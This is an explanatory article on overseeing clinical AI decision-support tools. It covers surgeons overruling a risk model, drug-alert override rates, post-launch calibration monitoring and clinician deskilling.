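The registration is unclear about what happens when a surgeon disagrees with the model. In some places the surgeon assesses risk with the model's help, and in others the model's estimate assigns the package. Suppose the model puts a patient in group B, but the surgeon has seen the patient struggle to cross the room and would choose group D. Under the first description the surgeon can change the group, but under the second the patient gets no extra preparation. The teams in the simulated conferences wanted to be able to overrule the tool in cases like this.

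Underestimating or overestimating a patient's risk can do harm. A patient wrongly placed in a low-risk group goes to surgery sooner and without extra preparation. A patient wrongly placed in a high-risk group may wait two to four weeks longer for a cancer operation, though the researchers cite evidence that such a delay does not reduce survival.

The trial does have safeguards. Only experienced colorectal surgeons can use the model, which seems sensible given how often wrong estimates misled junior doctors in the written-case experiments. The researchers will train users, track severe complications for 90 days after surgery and follow a safety plan that lets them change or stop the intervention.

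### What an override rate can hide

Records of how clinicians respond to treatment advice are scarce. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review of 11 studies, found none that reported how often clinicians agreed with or overrode the system's recommendations. Only two had planned in advance how to monitor adverse events. In one study of live cancer team meetings, which the review of colorectal decision-making cites, AI input refined 10.3% of final recommendations and replaced 3.4%. These percentages measure the AI's influence on recommendations but not whether patients were better off.

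Drug-safety alerts have a longer record. They usually follow rules written by people, such as a warning about an allergy or a dose that is too high for failing kidneys, but clinicians face a similar choice about whether to follow them. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) analysed 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. They reviewed patients' charts for a sample of the overrides and judged about half of the sampled overrides appropriate.

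The total conceals a striking contrast:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians were nearly always right to dismiss an allergy alert and nearly always wrong to dismiss a kidney alert. A manager who saw only the first column would miss this difference and conclude that clinicians treated both types alike. Allergy warnings often concern a mild past reaction or a drug the patient has since taken safely, so overriding them can be sound judgment. But clinicians who dismiss dozens of pointless warnings a week may start dismissing all warnings by reflex, including those about kidneys.

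A low override rate is just as ambiguous. The share of appropriate overrides also does not show how often clinicians accepted bad advice, because the reviewers looked only at rejected advice. To measure over-reliance, a hospital has to review a sample of accepted recommendations as well.

If a screen shows risks but doesn't recommend a drug, the clinician's choice can't be recorded as an override, so a different record is needed. The hospital could store the risks shown, the facts used to estimate them, the drug chosen and a short reason. Reviewers could then look for patterns. If clinicians in one clinic keep choosing the drug with the higher predicted risk and give "frailty" as the reason, the model probably lacks a measure of frailty, and the developer should add one.

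### Checking the model after launch

The version of a model that runs in a hospital may perform worse than the version its developers published. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model that predicts death in hospital after surgery. The full model used 58 features, and the version in the live record system used 32. The live version discriminated less well than the full model (C-index 0.874 against 0.925) but better than the ASA physical status (0.814), a simple grade that anaesthetists give before an operation. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the share of high-risk predictions that prove correct when deaths are rare, the live version was only slightly better than the ASA grade (0.111 against 0.103).

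Monitoring calibration takes a long time. Suppose the screen shows a 6% one-year risk of serious bleeding for drug A, but the true risk is 8%. The hospital decides to investigate if the number of bleeds is more than two standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen only about 2% or 3% of the time if the model were correct.

| Patients on A | Expected bleeds at 6% | Investigate above | Chance of catching the error |
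|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 18 | 26 | About 30% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 75 | About 70% |
| 2,000 | 120 | 141 | About 94% |

Because the risk covers a year, the hospital also has to wait a year after the last of these patients starts the drug. A small hospital might never collect enough cases alone, so there is good reason to pool results across hospitals or leave the task to the developer. A stricter limit would catch the error sooner but raise more false alarms. Predictions can alter the outcomes they predict, so a change in calibration should prompt an investigation before anyone retrains the model.

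Before launch, the hospital should also decide who has the authority to switch the display off, what result would justify doing so, and how clinicians will choose treatments while it is off. The Danish trial's safety plan is a starting point, but software in routine use may not have a responsible investigator or an end date, as a trial does.

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, call this kind of monitoring "algorithmovigilance", by analogy with the surveillance of medicines after approval. Such monitoring seems to be uncommon. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of deployed clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

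Yesil's headline is stronger than this finding. A hospital may monitor a system without describing how in a journal article, and clinicians may review each output even if no committee reviews the system. Yesil also does not name the review, so readers cannot check how its authors chose the studies. Even if the 12 were a random sample of deployments, as many as a quarter of all deployments could still have a formal mechanism. The review's authors propose a six-point checklist for governance from design to maintenance.

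Published studies also rarely measure patient outcomes. Of the 26 treatment studies that Strong and colleagues found, four did so. They covered asthma care, sepsis alerts, measurement of coronary arteries during a procedure and augmented-reality planning of operations. Of all 26 studies, 23 reported positive findings, three reported neutral or mixed ones and none reported negative ones. The findings are probably this favourable partly because of which studies researchers choose to publish and which outcomes they choose to measure.

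### Losing the skill to decide alone

Switching a system off is safe only if clinicians can still manage without it. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% afterwards.

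A drop of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study was not randomised. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier and had less time to look. If the doctors did lose skill, it was in spotting adenomas on a moving image, which may fade differently from the knowledge needed to choose a drug.

Using a tool for treatment advice could weaken or improve a GP's own prescribing. A GP who relies on PETRUSHKA for five years might forget how to balance the risk of weight gain against that of insomnia without it. The same GP might also learn from the tool that vortioxetine or mirtazapine suits some patients better than sertraline. The PETRUSHKA trial's outcomes concern patients during treatment, so they cannot show how the tool affects GPs' skills. A health service could find out by withdrawing the tool from randomly chosen practices for a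 few months, then comparing how many new patients stop their drug in those practices and in practices that never had it.
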